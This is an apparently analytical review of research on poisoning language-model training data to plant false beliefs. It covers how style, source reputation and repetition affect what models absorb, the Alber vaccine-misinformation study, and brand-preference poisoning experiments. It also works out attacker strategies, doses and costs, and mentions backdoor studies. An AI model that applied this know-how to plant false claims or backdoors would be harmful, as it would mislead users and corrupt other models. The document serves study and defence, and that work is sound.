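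The predictability of the errors had a clearer effect. Models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters assigned the correct solution a probability of about 55 to 57% when the wrong answer was chosen at random from the possible errors. That probability was 43 to 45% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern the models could learn. Lower confidence in the arithmetic may account for some of the drop, and the correct solution was still more probable than the particular wrong answer in the data.

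Models also failed to favor true text over consistent falsehoods in ordinary prose. Krestnikov took 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia and made false copies in which every "France" became "Japan", every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and so on. After training on an equal mixture, models ranked the true paragraph higher in 46 to 49% of pairs. The pairwise test is fair here because each paragraph had one false version.

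All this favours an attacker who makes the same false claim every time. If a fraction s of the documents is true and the rest divide evenly among N false answers, the true answer ranks first when s is greater than 1/(N + 1). That threshold is 20% of the documents when there are four false answers and 50% when there is only one. The answers that models wrote out fit this pattern. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter models solved 52.8% of test problems after training on random errors, and 35.5% after training on a consistent false rule.

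### Style, spelling and famous names

The way a text is written can also affect how much a model learns from it. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and gave each one two conflicting versions of their birth date, birthplace, university, degree subject and employer. For each person, five biographies in one style gave the first version, and five in another style gave the second. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both sets and used a preference score to see which version it favoured.

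| Comparison | Preference score for the first kind of text |
|---|---|
| Newspaper vs novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report vs novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper vs social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report vs social media | 59.1% |
| Correct vs poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper vs scientific report | 50.3% |

The preference for newspapers over novels held even when the test sentences were written like a novel (64.8%), so the model wasn't just matching the style of the prompt. Three other models, two of them Chinese and tested in Chinese, also favoured newspapers over social media, with scores from 57.2% to 77.3%. Within the Pythia family, the preference grew with model size.

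These scores can't be used directly as weights in the dilution formula, because they show only which version ranks higher. A slight advantage on every sentence would give a score of 100%, while a large advantage on a few sentences could give 55%. The preference also varied by kind of fact. The score for newspapers over novels was 80.1% on birth dates but only 55.0% on employers.

The extra weight that models give to formal writing helps protect the truth when an encyclopedia competes with a rumour on social media, but an attacker can gain the same advantage by writing like a newspaper and correcting spelling mistakes.

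Naming respected sources seems to give an attacker little help. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 documents supporting a false claim, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then rewrote the documents in several ways to see what mattered. The model adopted the claim to the same extent whether the documents attributed it to famous people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, though the rewriting also made the documents more generic. Stating the claim directly and keeping the documents consistent with the same story helped most, while making them look realistic mattered much less.

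The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues gave their model both versions equally often in the same training run, so a small advantage could decide which one ranked higher. Slocum and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of documents that all supported the false claim, which could hide a modest difference in weight. It is also possible that models respond to style but not to names.

### Sources with a track record

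Li and colleagues suspect that models favour newspaper style because newspaper-style text more often agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they started biographies with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper from one of two groups. For some people, further biographies without a named source supported one group's version more often than the other's. For the others, the data contained only two conflicting biographies, one from each group.

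When the further biographies split evenly, the model showed almost no preference between the groups. As the split became more lopsided, the model increasingly favoured the group with more support, even for people it had no other evidence about, so it had applied a group's record on some people to its claims about others. The same method changed the model's existing preferences. Its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared when the two had equal support and reversed when novels had nine times as much. The model therefore prefers sources that agree with other text, which favours true claims only where most text is right.

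Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that a source's record can affect how a model later learns from it. They gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on statements linking each alias to a name. Every statement began with one of two meaningless tags. In the first stage, the data also contained questions and answers about the people, which always agreed with the statements under one tag and always contradicted those under the other. In the second stage, the model trained on statements alone, about new aliases. It then answered questions about these aliases better when the statement had carried the tag that matched the answers in the first stage.

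The effect was small, and the data were far simpler than web text, but the effect grew with model size. In a variation on the experiment, the tags were right only 95% of the time, and the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular statement agreed with the questions and answers. False statements from the mostly reliable source influenced it more than true statements from the mostly unreliable one. An attacker might therefore do best to slip a false claim into an otherwise accurate site.

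In ordinary pretraining, models rarely see such clear labels. *The SMeL Test* (2025) points out that developers mix documents from many sources without metadata, so models have to distinguish sources mainly by superficial stylistic features. An attacker can copy a newspaper's style much more easily than they can publish on its website.

Some researchers have added each page's web address to the training text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens performed as well as a standard model trained on 100 billion, while adding document quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that addresses may teach models to prioritise useful sources, or may only help them organise what they learn. The first explanation would matter for poisoning, but these experiments measured general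 performance, not whether addresses make a model less likely to absorb a false claim.

### False statements that keep company

A model might also judge a claim by the other statements around it. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) suggested an early version of this idea, in which truthful authors resemble one another, for instance in style and in the facts they agree on, and models learn to represent them as a group, or "persona". A model that recognises the persona behind a text can then continue the text truthfully or untruthfully to match.

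Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open chatbot model, on true answers to questions about common misconceptions and tested it on 164 unrelated questions. Human judges rated 58.0% of its answers truthful, up from 31.7% before. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the figure to 6.7%. The facts in the training questions couldn't have helped with the test questions, so the researchers concluded that fine-tuning had changed the model's general tendency to answer truthfully. But the model may simply have learned to say "no", which is often the right answer in this dataset. On a second dataset, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54.2% to 59.4%, which is within the margin of error, although fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 30.7%.

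Joshi and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on equations attributed to different authors. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. In one version of the data, some authors mostly used the true meanings of all operators and others mostly used the false ones. Models trained on this version correctly extended a truthful author's habits to an operator they had never seen that author use. In another version, the main authors were truthful about some operators and untruthful about others. Models trained on this version did not generalise reliably, and gave false answers even for the most truthful author. Someone who lies about one vaccine but is otherwise truthful resembles these mixed authors more than the consistently untruthful ones.

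Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, studied a simpler form of the idea, which needs no difference in style. Suppose a text states two facts, and both are correct with probability ρ. Otherwise, random answers replace both. A model that can tell from the first fact which kind of text it is reading will predict the second one better. When there are many possible answers, the average saving in loss approaches

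H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. This is 1 bit if half of the texts are false, but only about 0.08 bits if 1% are. Even at 1%, small models learned the distinction. They memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training steps. After about 7,500, their internal states separated true texts from false ones, and they became less confident in the memorised answer when the first fact was false. "True" in this experiment just means the usual answer for a given subject, so a widely repeated falsehood would count as true.

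The argument depends on false statements clustering together in real text, and the evidence for that is indirect. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event according to whether the article reported that it happened. About 2.1% of the events were labelled as certainly not having happened. Among pairs of events from the same article, 0.090% both had this label, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance. But an article can accurately report that something didn't happen, so a story about a cancelled concert and a postponed match could contain two such events and no false claims.

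Evidence from a trained model is more direct. Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, gave the correct ending of a simple factual sentence about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after true ones. Those sentences were in the prompt, but if models learn from training documents in a similar way, a page full of falsehoods will mostly affect answers in similarly unreliable contexts, while a single false claim among accurate statements will affect answers in more contexts.

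### Repetition and paraphrase

An attacker can publish one page many times, paraphrase it, or write many different pages that make the same claim. Slocum and colleagues compared these options while keeping the total amount of training fixed. For the more plausible false claims, far fewer unique documents worked just as well when each was repeated more often. Variety did help with blatantly false claims. In one case, the model's answers matched the claim 80% of the time with 40,000 unique documents, but 50% of the time with 2,000.

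Replacing the varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description had little effect on the model's answers to direct questions about the claim. But the model used the claim much less in tasks where it was only indirectly relevant, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Preference scores are based on direct questions about a claim, so they may not reflect the benefit of variety.

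Both findings come from fine-tuning on well over the 250 documents used in the backdoor study. The model typically adopted false claims after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. The attack should have been easier because the documents came later in training, but the model had already learned true information that contradicted most of the claims.

Repetition also matters when the conflicting text is in the prompt, as it is with retrieval. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 models on pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product. The models generally favoured a table attributed to a government agency over one attributed to a social media user. When the social media table appeared twice, with the same user named both times, all 13 models switched to favouring it. Naming two users above a single copy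 had much less effect, and the models still favoured the government table. Repeating the text therefore influenced the models more than adding a second source did.

Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition was usually not enough to restore their original preferences. In a 4-billion-parameter model, additional fine-tuning combined with an instruction about credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%. Models may weigh repeated text differently during pretraining, because the copies are spread over many training steps.

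### Consequences for an attacker

These results favour an attacker who repeats one claim in the same form, states it plainly in a formal style, and surrounds it with accurate information. Documents written this way avoid most of the disadvantages of scattered errors, careless writing and obviously unreliable sources. But they also look much like the true documents, so they may gain little more than equal weight.

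On a well-documented topic, a few false documents would need more than equal weight to compete with the true ones. For 250 false documents to match 500,000 true ones, each would have to weigh as much as 2,000 true documents. None of these experiments suggests a difference that large, although none measured the weights in large-scale pretraining. Larger models prefer formal text more strongly, but that wouldn't offset a growing corpus unless the attacker's pages looked more reliable than the true ones. Many of the true pages on a common disease come from newspapers, journals and reference works.

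Poisoning is harder if the model can tell the attacker's pages from others. Suppose he sets up 50 new websites that praise one brand of printer and also publish invented product tests. If other pages contradict those tests, the model may learn to discount everything on the sites, including claims about the printer that nobody else has checked. He can reduce that risk by keeping the rest of each site accurate or by placing the claim on an established site, but either takes more work than publishing 250 pages.

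## Medical misinformation in pretraining data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known attempt to plant false claims on a well-documented subject. The researchers trained language models from scratch on a public corpus after replacing a small part of the text with false medical articles. They report that a model became more likely to produce harmful medical text when misinformation about vaccines replaced 0.001% of its training tokens. This figure is the misinformation's share of the whole corpus, but the dilution argument depends on its share of the text about vaccines.

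### The corpus and the false articles

The corpus was the Pile, which the research group EleutherAI compiled from 22 sources, including web pages, books, computer code and research papers. *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022) lists 211 million documents. About 18.6 million of them come from PubMed Abstracts and PubMed Central, two collections of biomedical papers that make up 13% of the text by size. False medical claims in the Pile therefore compete with a large body of biomedical research.

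The researchers attacked ten terms each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and kept other terms from these fields as controls. For each attacked term, they used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to write 5,000 false articles in the style of medical research, or 150,000 in all. The articles averaged 600 tokens, and every 50,000 cost less than $100 to generate.

A real attacker could have placed these articles in only some of the Pile's sources. The study's supplement classifies a source as vulnerable if an outsider could have inserted misinformation into it when EleutherAI collected the data, and as stable otherwise. Vulnerable sources include general web pages, GitHub and YouTube subtitles, while PubMed, patents and court opinions are stable. Wikipedia counts as stable because its editors police it, although vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. According to the review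 article *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the corpus came from unmoderated web sources.

### The first set of models

The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters, each on 31.4 billion tokens. One was a clean baseline. For the other six, the researchers replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text with false articles.

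At the lower dose, 0.5%, a model trained on about 157 million poisoned tokens, several hundred times as many as in the 250-document backdoor attack of Souly and colleagues. The 50,000 articles for one field contain about 30 million tokens, so if each model's poison came from a single field, the model trained on each false article about five times at the lower dose and ten times at the higher one.

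The doses were also large relative to the true text on many of the attacked terms. With ten terms sharing the poison equally, each received about 15.7 million false tokens at the 0.5% dose. If 0.01% of the Pile concerned a particular drug, a model would have trained on about 3.1 million ordinary tokens about it, and the poison would have made up 83% of the text on that drug. For a common condition that took up 0.1% of the Pile, the poison would have made up 33% of the text at the same dose.

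The researchers tested the models by giving them the beginnings of sentences to complete, such as a medical term followed by "treatment" or "risks". They also substituted synonyms for the term. Medical experts then checked the completions for harmful content, without knowing which model had written them. *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a news report republished on the Kowatek blog, gives the number of completions as 5,400.

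The poisoned models produced more harmful content than the baseline, even at 0.5%. According to the same report, their output included denials that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants are effective, and claims that metoprolol, a drug for high blood pressure, can treat asthma.

Harmful content also increased on medical concepts that the false articles did not target. A narrow version of the topic-share rule does not easily explain this, because the poison's share of the text on those concepts was zero or close to it. The models may have learned to continue medical text as an unreliable article would, much as the small models of Joshi and colleagues extended an author's untruthfulness to new subjects. If so, the relevant topic is medicine as a whole. At the 0.5% dose, the poison equaled nearly 4% of the biomedical papers in the training text, a small but not negligible amount.

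A less interesting explanation is that the false articles also discussed concepts that weren't on the list of targets. A false article about one blood-pressure drug will probably mention others, and one about a neurosurgical operation may misdescribe the condition it treats. Telling the explanations apart would require measuring harm rates on concepts that never appear in the false articles.

### The vaccine experiments

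The researchers then narrowed the attack to vaccines and lowered the dose. They also trained larger models, with 4 billion parameters, on 104.7 billion tokens. The smallest dose that significantly increased harmful output was 0.001%, in one of these larger models. In *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, Tangermann quotes the paper's result that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%, and that the attack took 2,000 articles that cost $5 to generate.

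"A 4.8% increase" can mean 4.8 percentage points or 4.8% of the baseline rate. If 20% of a clean model's passages are harmful, the poisoned model's rate would be 24.8% under the first reading and about 21% under the second. Carew, who summarized the study for physicians, reports a P-value of 0.038, which favours the first reading. Assuming a 20% baseline and the kind of test the researchers used elsewhere in the study, a rise of 4.8 points would produce that P-value with about 470 passages from each model, while a rise of one point would require about 11,000, far more than anyone seems to have read. The attack therefore probably made about one additional passage in every 20 harmful.

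Tangermann's article opens by saying that at this dose "the entire thing falls apart", which greatly exaggerates an effect of that size. The evidence for the effect is also fairly weak. The tests in the supplement are one-tailed, so they can detect a change in only one direction. If the headline result comes from such a test, a two-tailed version would give a P-value of about 0.08, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A test of this kind also treats the passages as independent, although many came from similar prompts to the same model. It can't account for differences between training runs either, and two clean models trained with different random seeds may well differ somewhat in how often they write harmful text. Souly and colleagues trained three models for every configuration, whereas the vaccine result at 0.001% seems to rest on a single poisoned model.

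The result is still plausible, because larger doses also increased harmful output and it would be surprising if the effect vanished entirely just below them. But 0.001% is better read as the lowest dose at which this experiment could detect an effect than as a threshold for poisoning.

The choice of prompts probably affected the size of the rise. The vaccine experiments used ten openings, six of which concerned risks, side effects, dangers, safety or what a vaccine may cause. A worried parent might type these phrases into a search engine, although *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls the prompts adversarial. The phrases also resemble the openings of pages that criticize vaccines. If models learn different answers for different contexts, these prompts would elicit the misinformation more than a question like "Which diseases does the measles vaccine prevent?"

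The harm rate is based on medical reviewers' judgments of whatever the model wrote, whereas a preference score compares two fixed answers. A passage could count as harmful because it repeated a planted claim or because a small model made its own mistake. The harm rate captures claims that no experimenter listed in advance, and it reflects what a reader of the model's text would see. But a rise in the harm rate doesn't show which belief changed or whether the model came to prefer the false answer.

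The models had only been pretrained, so they continued text instead of answering questions as a chatbot would. Since the researchers sampled the continuations, a false claim could appear even where the model assigned the true one a higher probability. We can't tell from these runs whether post-training would suppress such claims or leave them in place.

### Why the benchmarks missed it

The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on standard tests. LAMBADA and HellaSwag measure general language ability and common sense. The others consist of medical questions, including 1,273 from American licensing exams (MedQA) and 4,183 from Indian entrance exams (MedMCQA). Language models sometimes favour an option because of its position in the list, so the researchers presented the choices in every possible order and averaged the probabilities.

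The unchanged scores are to be expected from a narrow attack. If 1% of the MedMCQA questions (about 42) concern vaccines and the poison changes the answer to one in 20 of those, about two answers change and the score moves by about 0.05 percentage points. On the shortest medical tests, with fewer than 300 questions, chance alone can move a score by two or three points. Models this small also know little medicine and mostly guess, so there are few correct answers for the poison to change.

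A developer therefore learns almost nothing about a model's particular belief by giving it a general medical exam. The researchers propose checking the model's output against a database of medical relationships, a method that caught 91.9% of harmful content.

### Converting the percentage into a count

One million tokens is 0.001% of 100 billion, and the researchers equate that with 2,000 articles, or about 500 tokens each. The vaccine attack therefore used eight times as many documents as the 250-document backdoor attack, and about two and a half times as many tokens. The two attacks are much closer in size than they appear from their headlines, although the vaccine attack only slightly raised the rate of harmful text.

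The count is less exact because of how the poison entered training. For the first set of models, each training step used a batch of 512 passages of 2,048 tokens, which the software divided among several processors. The software randomly replaced one processor's whole portion of text from the Pile with false articles, rather than scattering individual articles through the corpus. This gives the intended percentage on average, and with large doses the actual percentage is close to that average.

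At a dose of 0.001%, the model may not have received the intended amount of poison. That dose is only about 511 of the more than 51 million passages in the training run. If the vaccine runs used the same procedure and eight processors shared each batch equally, each processor's portion would hold 64 passages, and the whole dose would be about eight randomly drawn portions. With so few draws, the model could easily have trained on a third more poison than intended, or a third less.

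Clumping may also affect how well the poison works. If a model has to encounter the poison at many separate training steps, as the backdoor study suggested, 2,000 articles spread evenly through the corpus might do more harm than the same articles in eight clumps. Clarke and colleagues found a related effect in fine-tuning. With 500 poisoned examples, extra clean data weakened the planted behaviour once batches averaged less than one poisoned example, but with 1,500, the behaviour persisted even at an average of 0.48. A larger corpus could therefore weaken an attack by spacing out the poison, even if the added text is unrelated to the topic.

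### Estimating the topic share for vaccines

If a fraction v of the Pile's tokens is about vaccines, then poison amounting to 0.001% of tokens has a topic share of 0.001% / (0.001% + v). The table shows this share for three values of v.

| Share of the Pile that concerns vaccines | Ordinary tokens about vaccines, out of 100 billion | Topic share of one million poisoned tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 million | 9.1% |
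| 0.1% | 100 million | 1.0% |
| 1% | 1 billion | 0.1% |

The biomedical papers help narrow the range. If one in 100 of them concerns vaccines, and those papers are of typical length, they alone make up 0.13% of the Pile, which gives a topic share of about 0.75%. Counting news stories, web pages and books about vaccines would lower that share further. The share would also be lower if the papers are among the sources that the Pile repeats.

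Counting documents instead of tokens raises the estimate, because a false article is much shorter than a full research paper. At about four characters per token, the training run covered some 100 million documents, of which about 88,000 would be biomedical papers or abstracts on vaccines. Against these, 2,000 false articles have a topic share of about 2%. Both estimates depend on the assumed one in 100, and either could be several times too high or too low.

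The poison made up one part in 100,000 of the corpus, but perhaps one part in 50 to 150 of the text about vaccines. With equal weights, the dilution formula predicts that the model would give the false answer about 0.75 to 2% of the time, whereas the observed rise in harmful passages was 4.8 points. To account for that rise, each false article would have to weigh a few times as much as a true document, or about seven times as much if one counts tokens.

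A narrower definition of the topic removes most of the gap. Many vaccine papers are about manufacturing, animal trials or the immune response to one protein, and have little bearing on whether a vaccine is safe. If only a tenth of the vaccine text competes with the planted claims, the planted text's share of the topic's tokens rises to about 7%, and equal weights would predict slightly more harm than the reviewers found. The comparison is still loose, because one passage can contain several claims and the formula applies to the answer to a single question.

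Some vaccines also had far less competing text than others. EleutherAI finished collecting the Pile before September 2020, and the first large covid-19 vaccine trials reported results that November. The clean text could discuss candidate vaccines and vaccination in general, but not those results. If the false articles made claims about covid-19 vaccines, little of the clean text directly contradicted those claims. An average harm rate over many vaccines may therefore combine a strong effect on new ones with a weak effect on old ones.

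The result is thus equally compatible with topic share determining the poison's effect and with a fixed poison count being enough. The researchers raised the dose by replacing more of the same corpus, so the poison count, the corpus share and the topic share all rose together. Comparing the two model sizes doesn't separate these measures either. Both sizes trained on the Pile, so an equal corpus share meant a roughly equal topic share. The larger models also had a different learning-rate schedule, which would complicate any comparison at an equal count.

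The first set of models offers a better test. Every attacked term had the same number of false articles, but the terms differed widely in how often they appear in the Pile. Depression, stroke and blood pressure were among the most frequent, while specific drug names were among the rarest. Harmful content should have risen about equally for rare and common terms if the effect depends on the number of false articles, but most for the rare drugs if it depends on their share of the topic. Comparing the terms would still require some care, because a small model makes more mistakes about rare drugs even without poison.

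### Extrapolating to larger models

Alber and colleagues extrapolated from their experiment that the vaccine attack would take 40,000 articles against Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2's corpus is 20 times the size of the one in their experiment, which used 2,000 articles, so the estimate assumes that the attacker has to keep the articles' share of the corpus at 0.001%.

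The researchers poisoned only their own models, which are much smaller than GPT-4 and Llama 2, although NYU Langone, the medical centre where some of them work, gives the impression that they injected misinformation into those two models. The figure for Llama 2 therefore rests entirely on the assumption about corpus share, and other assumptions lead to very different numbers. The table below assumes 500 tokens per article and uses the token-based estimate above, in which vaccines take up 0.13% of the Pile.

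| What has to stay the same as in the experiment | False articles needed for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Poison count | 2,000 |
| Corpus share | 40,000 |
| Topic share, if vaccines take up 0.03% of the new corpus | 9,000 |
| Topic share, if they take up 0.13%, as in the Pile | 40,000 |
| Topic share, if they take up 0.5% | 150,000 |

Calculations based on corpus share and topic share give the same result only if the larger corpus devotes the same proportion of its text to vaccines, and it may well devote less or more. A corpus of mostly web pages probably has a smaller proportion of biomedical papers than the Pile, which would make the attack easier. But a corpus collected after 2020 includes a large amount of writing about covid-19 vaccination. Much of that writing supports vaccines and would dilute the poison, though some of it already contains the attacker's claims.

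The choice of rule barely affects the cost of writing the articles. At the researchers' price of $5 for 2,000 articles, 150,000 would cost $375. According to the news report on Kowatek's blog, they estimated that attacking the largest models of the time would cost under $1,000. The choice of rule matters far more for publishing. A single person could plausibly put 2,000 articles online, but publishing 150,000 would require many websites or a way to post in bulk, and a developer would be more likely to notice them.

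Some medical writers have since made the opposite assumption. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026) says that 250 to 500 poisoned samples are enough for a 60 to 80% success rate against language models used for clinical documentation and diagnosis. The model sizes it gives, from 0.6 to 13 billion parameters, match those in the backdoor study by Souly and colleagues. Anyone who applies that count to a false belief about a treatment assumes that the true medical literature does not weaken the poison's effect. The figure of 40,000 articles depends on the assumption that text about vaccines dilutes the poison as much as text about anything else. The vaccine experiments tested neither assumption, because the researchers never varied the amount of true text about vaccines while keeping the false articles fixed.

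## Pretraining experiments on product preferences and false comparisons

Two groups have tested belief poisoning with preference scores instead of reviewers' judgments. Both trained models from scratch on text that included planted comparisons, such as which of two brands is better. Zhang and colleagues did this first, at a single dose. Graf and colleagues later used three doses on models of five sizes. Before fine-tuning, the results from Graf and colleagues follow the number of poisoned tokens much more closely than the poison's share of the corpus. This favours the view that poisoning takes a fixed number of tokens over the view that clean text dilutes the poison, although the larger models differed from the smaller ones in more than the amount of clean text.

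### One hundred planted comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained models with 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on the same 100 billion tokens from Dolma, the open corpus used to train the original OLMo models, with the poison inserted at random positions.

The belief poison covered 50 pairs of competing products and 50 factual comparisons. For each product pair, such as Fitbit and Garmin, the researchers picked the favoured brand at random. For the factual comparisons they planted the false answer, for example that Mont Blanc is taller than Mount Everest or that a hippopotamus weighs more than an elephant. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 50 questions about each pair, and two answers to each question, one for each side. The researchers planted 40 of the questions with the attacker's answer and kept the other 10 for testing.

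The held-out questions about a product pair cover different qualities, such as reliability, ink use or suitability for large print jobs, so a model that favours HP on a quality missing from the poison has picked up a general preference for the brand. Held-out questions about a factual pair mostly ask for the same fact in other words, so the model only has to recognise a paraphrase.

An attacker can't know which markers a chatbot's developer will use to separate the user's words from the assistant's. The researchers therefore wrote the poison in the chat formats of five existing models and used a different format for post-training. They fine-tuned their own models on example conversations and on answers selected for safety, then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

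After both stages, the poisoned models still preferred the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, in both product and factual comparisons. The paper reports the size of these shifts only in bar charts, whose scale ends at 25 percentage points for both kinds of comparison. The attack therefore changed the net result on at most about a quarter of the test questions. Some replies did much more than state a preference. When asked about Texas and California, the 7-billion-parameter model gave their areas as 121,500 and 126,500 square miles, while the real areas are about 269,000 and 164,000.

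The gibberish backdoor in the same study, also at 0.1% of the corpus, worked on up to 100% of prompts. Beliefs may be easier to poison than this contrast suggests, because the backdoor's 100 million tokens all taught one behaviour, while the belief poison was spread over 100 comparisons. The researchers describe seven poisoning settings, six of them for backdoors, so a single set of models must have received all 100 comparisons. Each comparison then got about one million tokens, as much as the smallest dose of vaccine misinformation that Alber and colleagues used in a corpus of about the same size. If a dialogue takes about 40 tokens, each dialogue appeared roughly 600 times.

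Preference scores also have less room to rise. A clean model should favour a randomly chosen brand about half the time, so even a perfect attack on product preferences would add only about 50 percentage points.

### The 0.001% figure

The study's best-known result, that poisoning can survive post-training at 0.001% of the corpus, comes only from the gibberish backdoor. Because pretraining is expensive, Zhang and colleagues used only this attack, their most potent, for the runs at 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001%. They never trained a model with belief poison below 0.1% of the corpus.

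The poison for each comparison made up about 0.001% of the corpus on average, but one planted comparison might not work at that dose by itself, because the other 99 may have helped. With 50 false comparisons in the poison, the models may have learned to get comparisons wrong in general. Scores on comparisons absent from the poison could rule this out, but the paper reports scores only for the poisoned pairs.

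The study is more informative about model size because all five models trained on the same text, with the same poison count, corpus share and topic share. Zhang and colleagues saw no clear relation between model size and how well the belief attack worked, but they suggest that their models may not have trained for long enough to show one. Their training sample was about one-twentieth the size of Dolma, and their clean models scored 21 to 25% on one set of difficult science questions, about the same as guessing. It is easier to teach a falsehood about hippos and elephants to a model that hasn't yet learned the truth, so the factual half of the experiment may have been easier for the attacker than it would be with a fully trained model.

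With only one dose and one corpus size, the experiment can't separate count from share.

### Three brand pairs at three doses

Graf and colleagues published their training experiments in July 2026, as part of a study of how website comments enter training corpora. They planted a preference for one company in each of three pairs: Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. The poison was a set of short exchanges that someone could post under an article. In one, the question is which planes pilots prefer to fly, and the answer is three sentences praising Boeing's cockpits.

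The models were trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so their corpora ranged from 2.6 billion tokens for the smallest model to 52 billion for the largest. The amount of clean text about Boeing and Airbus in a corpus of this kind should grow roughly in proportion to its size, so the experiment comes closer to testing dilution than the backdoor study by Souly and colleagues does.

The table shows results before fine-tuning. The clean score is how often an unpoisoned model of the same size favours the attacker's choice, and the other columns show the change from that score in percentage points.

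| Parameters | Clean score | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 |
| 150 million | 53.2% | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 |
| 709 million | 52.1% | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 |

Corpus share alone does not determine the effect. From the smallest model to the largest, the shift nearly quadruples in the 0.001% column and doubles in the 0.01% column. Only the 0.1% column is flat, with every model scoring between 71.5% and 73.9%, which looks like a ceiling.

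### The same results by count

Graf and colleagues report their results by poisoning rate. Their table doesn't give the number of poisoned tokens, but multiplying a model's parameter count by 40 and then by the rate gives an approximate figure. These figures range from 26,000 to 52 million tokens. In order of increasing token count, the shifts are 3.0, 4.7, 6.5, 9.5, 11.1, 11.2, 16.0 and 15.1 points, and from 2.6 million tokens upwards they stay between 17.6 and 20.7. The shifts rise almost without interruption, even though small and large models alternate in the sequence.

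Several models trained on similar amounts of poison and very different amounts of clean text:

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Corpus (tokens) | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | +9.5 |
| 0.28 million | 709 million | 28 billion | +11.1 |
| 0.52 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +11.2 |
| 0.60 million | 150 million | 6 billion | +16.0 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 2.6 billion | +18.6 |
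| 2.8 million | 709 million | 28 billion | +17.6 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3 billion | 52 billion | +18.7 |
| 6.0 million | 150 million | 6 billion | +20.1 |

The first two rows are the best evidence that the effect depends on the amount of poison rather than its share of the training data. The 709-million-parameter model trained on eleven times as much clean text as the 65-million-parameter model, with about the same amount of poison. According to the dilution formula, if competing text had been plentiful and the weights had stayed the same, the odds of the attacker's answer would have fallen by a factor of about ten, but the shift was slightly larger than in the smaller model.

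The next two rows fit less well. The model with 1.3 billion parameters got 13% less poison than the one with 150 million, in a corpus nearly nine times as large, and its shift was almost five points smaller. The rest of the sequence suggests that the difference in poison accounts for less than one of those points. Dilution could explain the remainder, or the 150-million-parameter model's score could be unusually high. Its shift exceeds that of the 260-million-parameter model at the same rate, even though the 260-million-parameter model trained on more poison.

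The 250-document backdoor took about 420,000 tokens. Doses of 280,000 and 520,000 tokens moved the preferences of the two largest models by about 11 points, so roughly the same amount of text produced a reliable backdoor in one study and a modest shift towards a brand in the other. The belief attack uses many more documents, though, since 420,000 tokens make about 7,000 exchanges of 60 tokens each. If the three brand pairs shared one budget within each model, the dose per pair was a third of the figures here, but the comparisons between models are unaffected.

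### Other explanations for the match

Model size is the most serious complication, because the model trained on eleven times as much clean text also had eleven times as many parameters. Corpus share may matter after all, with larger models responding to smaller shares, as they did in the biography experiments of Gu and colleagues.

This explanation of the first two rows requires the 709-million-parameter model to respond to a given share as strongly as the smallest model responds to ten times that share. Sensitivity would then have risen almost exactly in proportion to the size of the corpus, which would be quite a coincidence. Zhang and colleagues also found no clear size effect, which is further evidence against this explanation, but they measured beliefs only after post-training, which may have hidden an effect.

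To measure general damage from poisoning, Halder and colleagues corrupted part of the training text of OLMo-style models and tested how much worse the models predicted clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately Cεᵃ, where ε is the poison rate, and both C and a rose with model size. A higher C increases the damage, but a higher a reduces it at low poison rates, so the trend doesn't by itself imply that larger models are more sensitive to small doses. It does suggest that one can't assume models of every size respond the same way.

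The researchers could have separated the two explanations by training models of the same size on different amounts of clean text, as Souly and colleagues did in their backdoor experiments.

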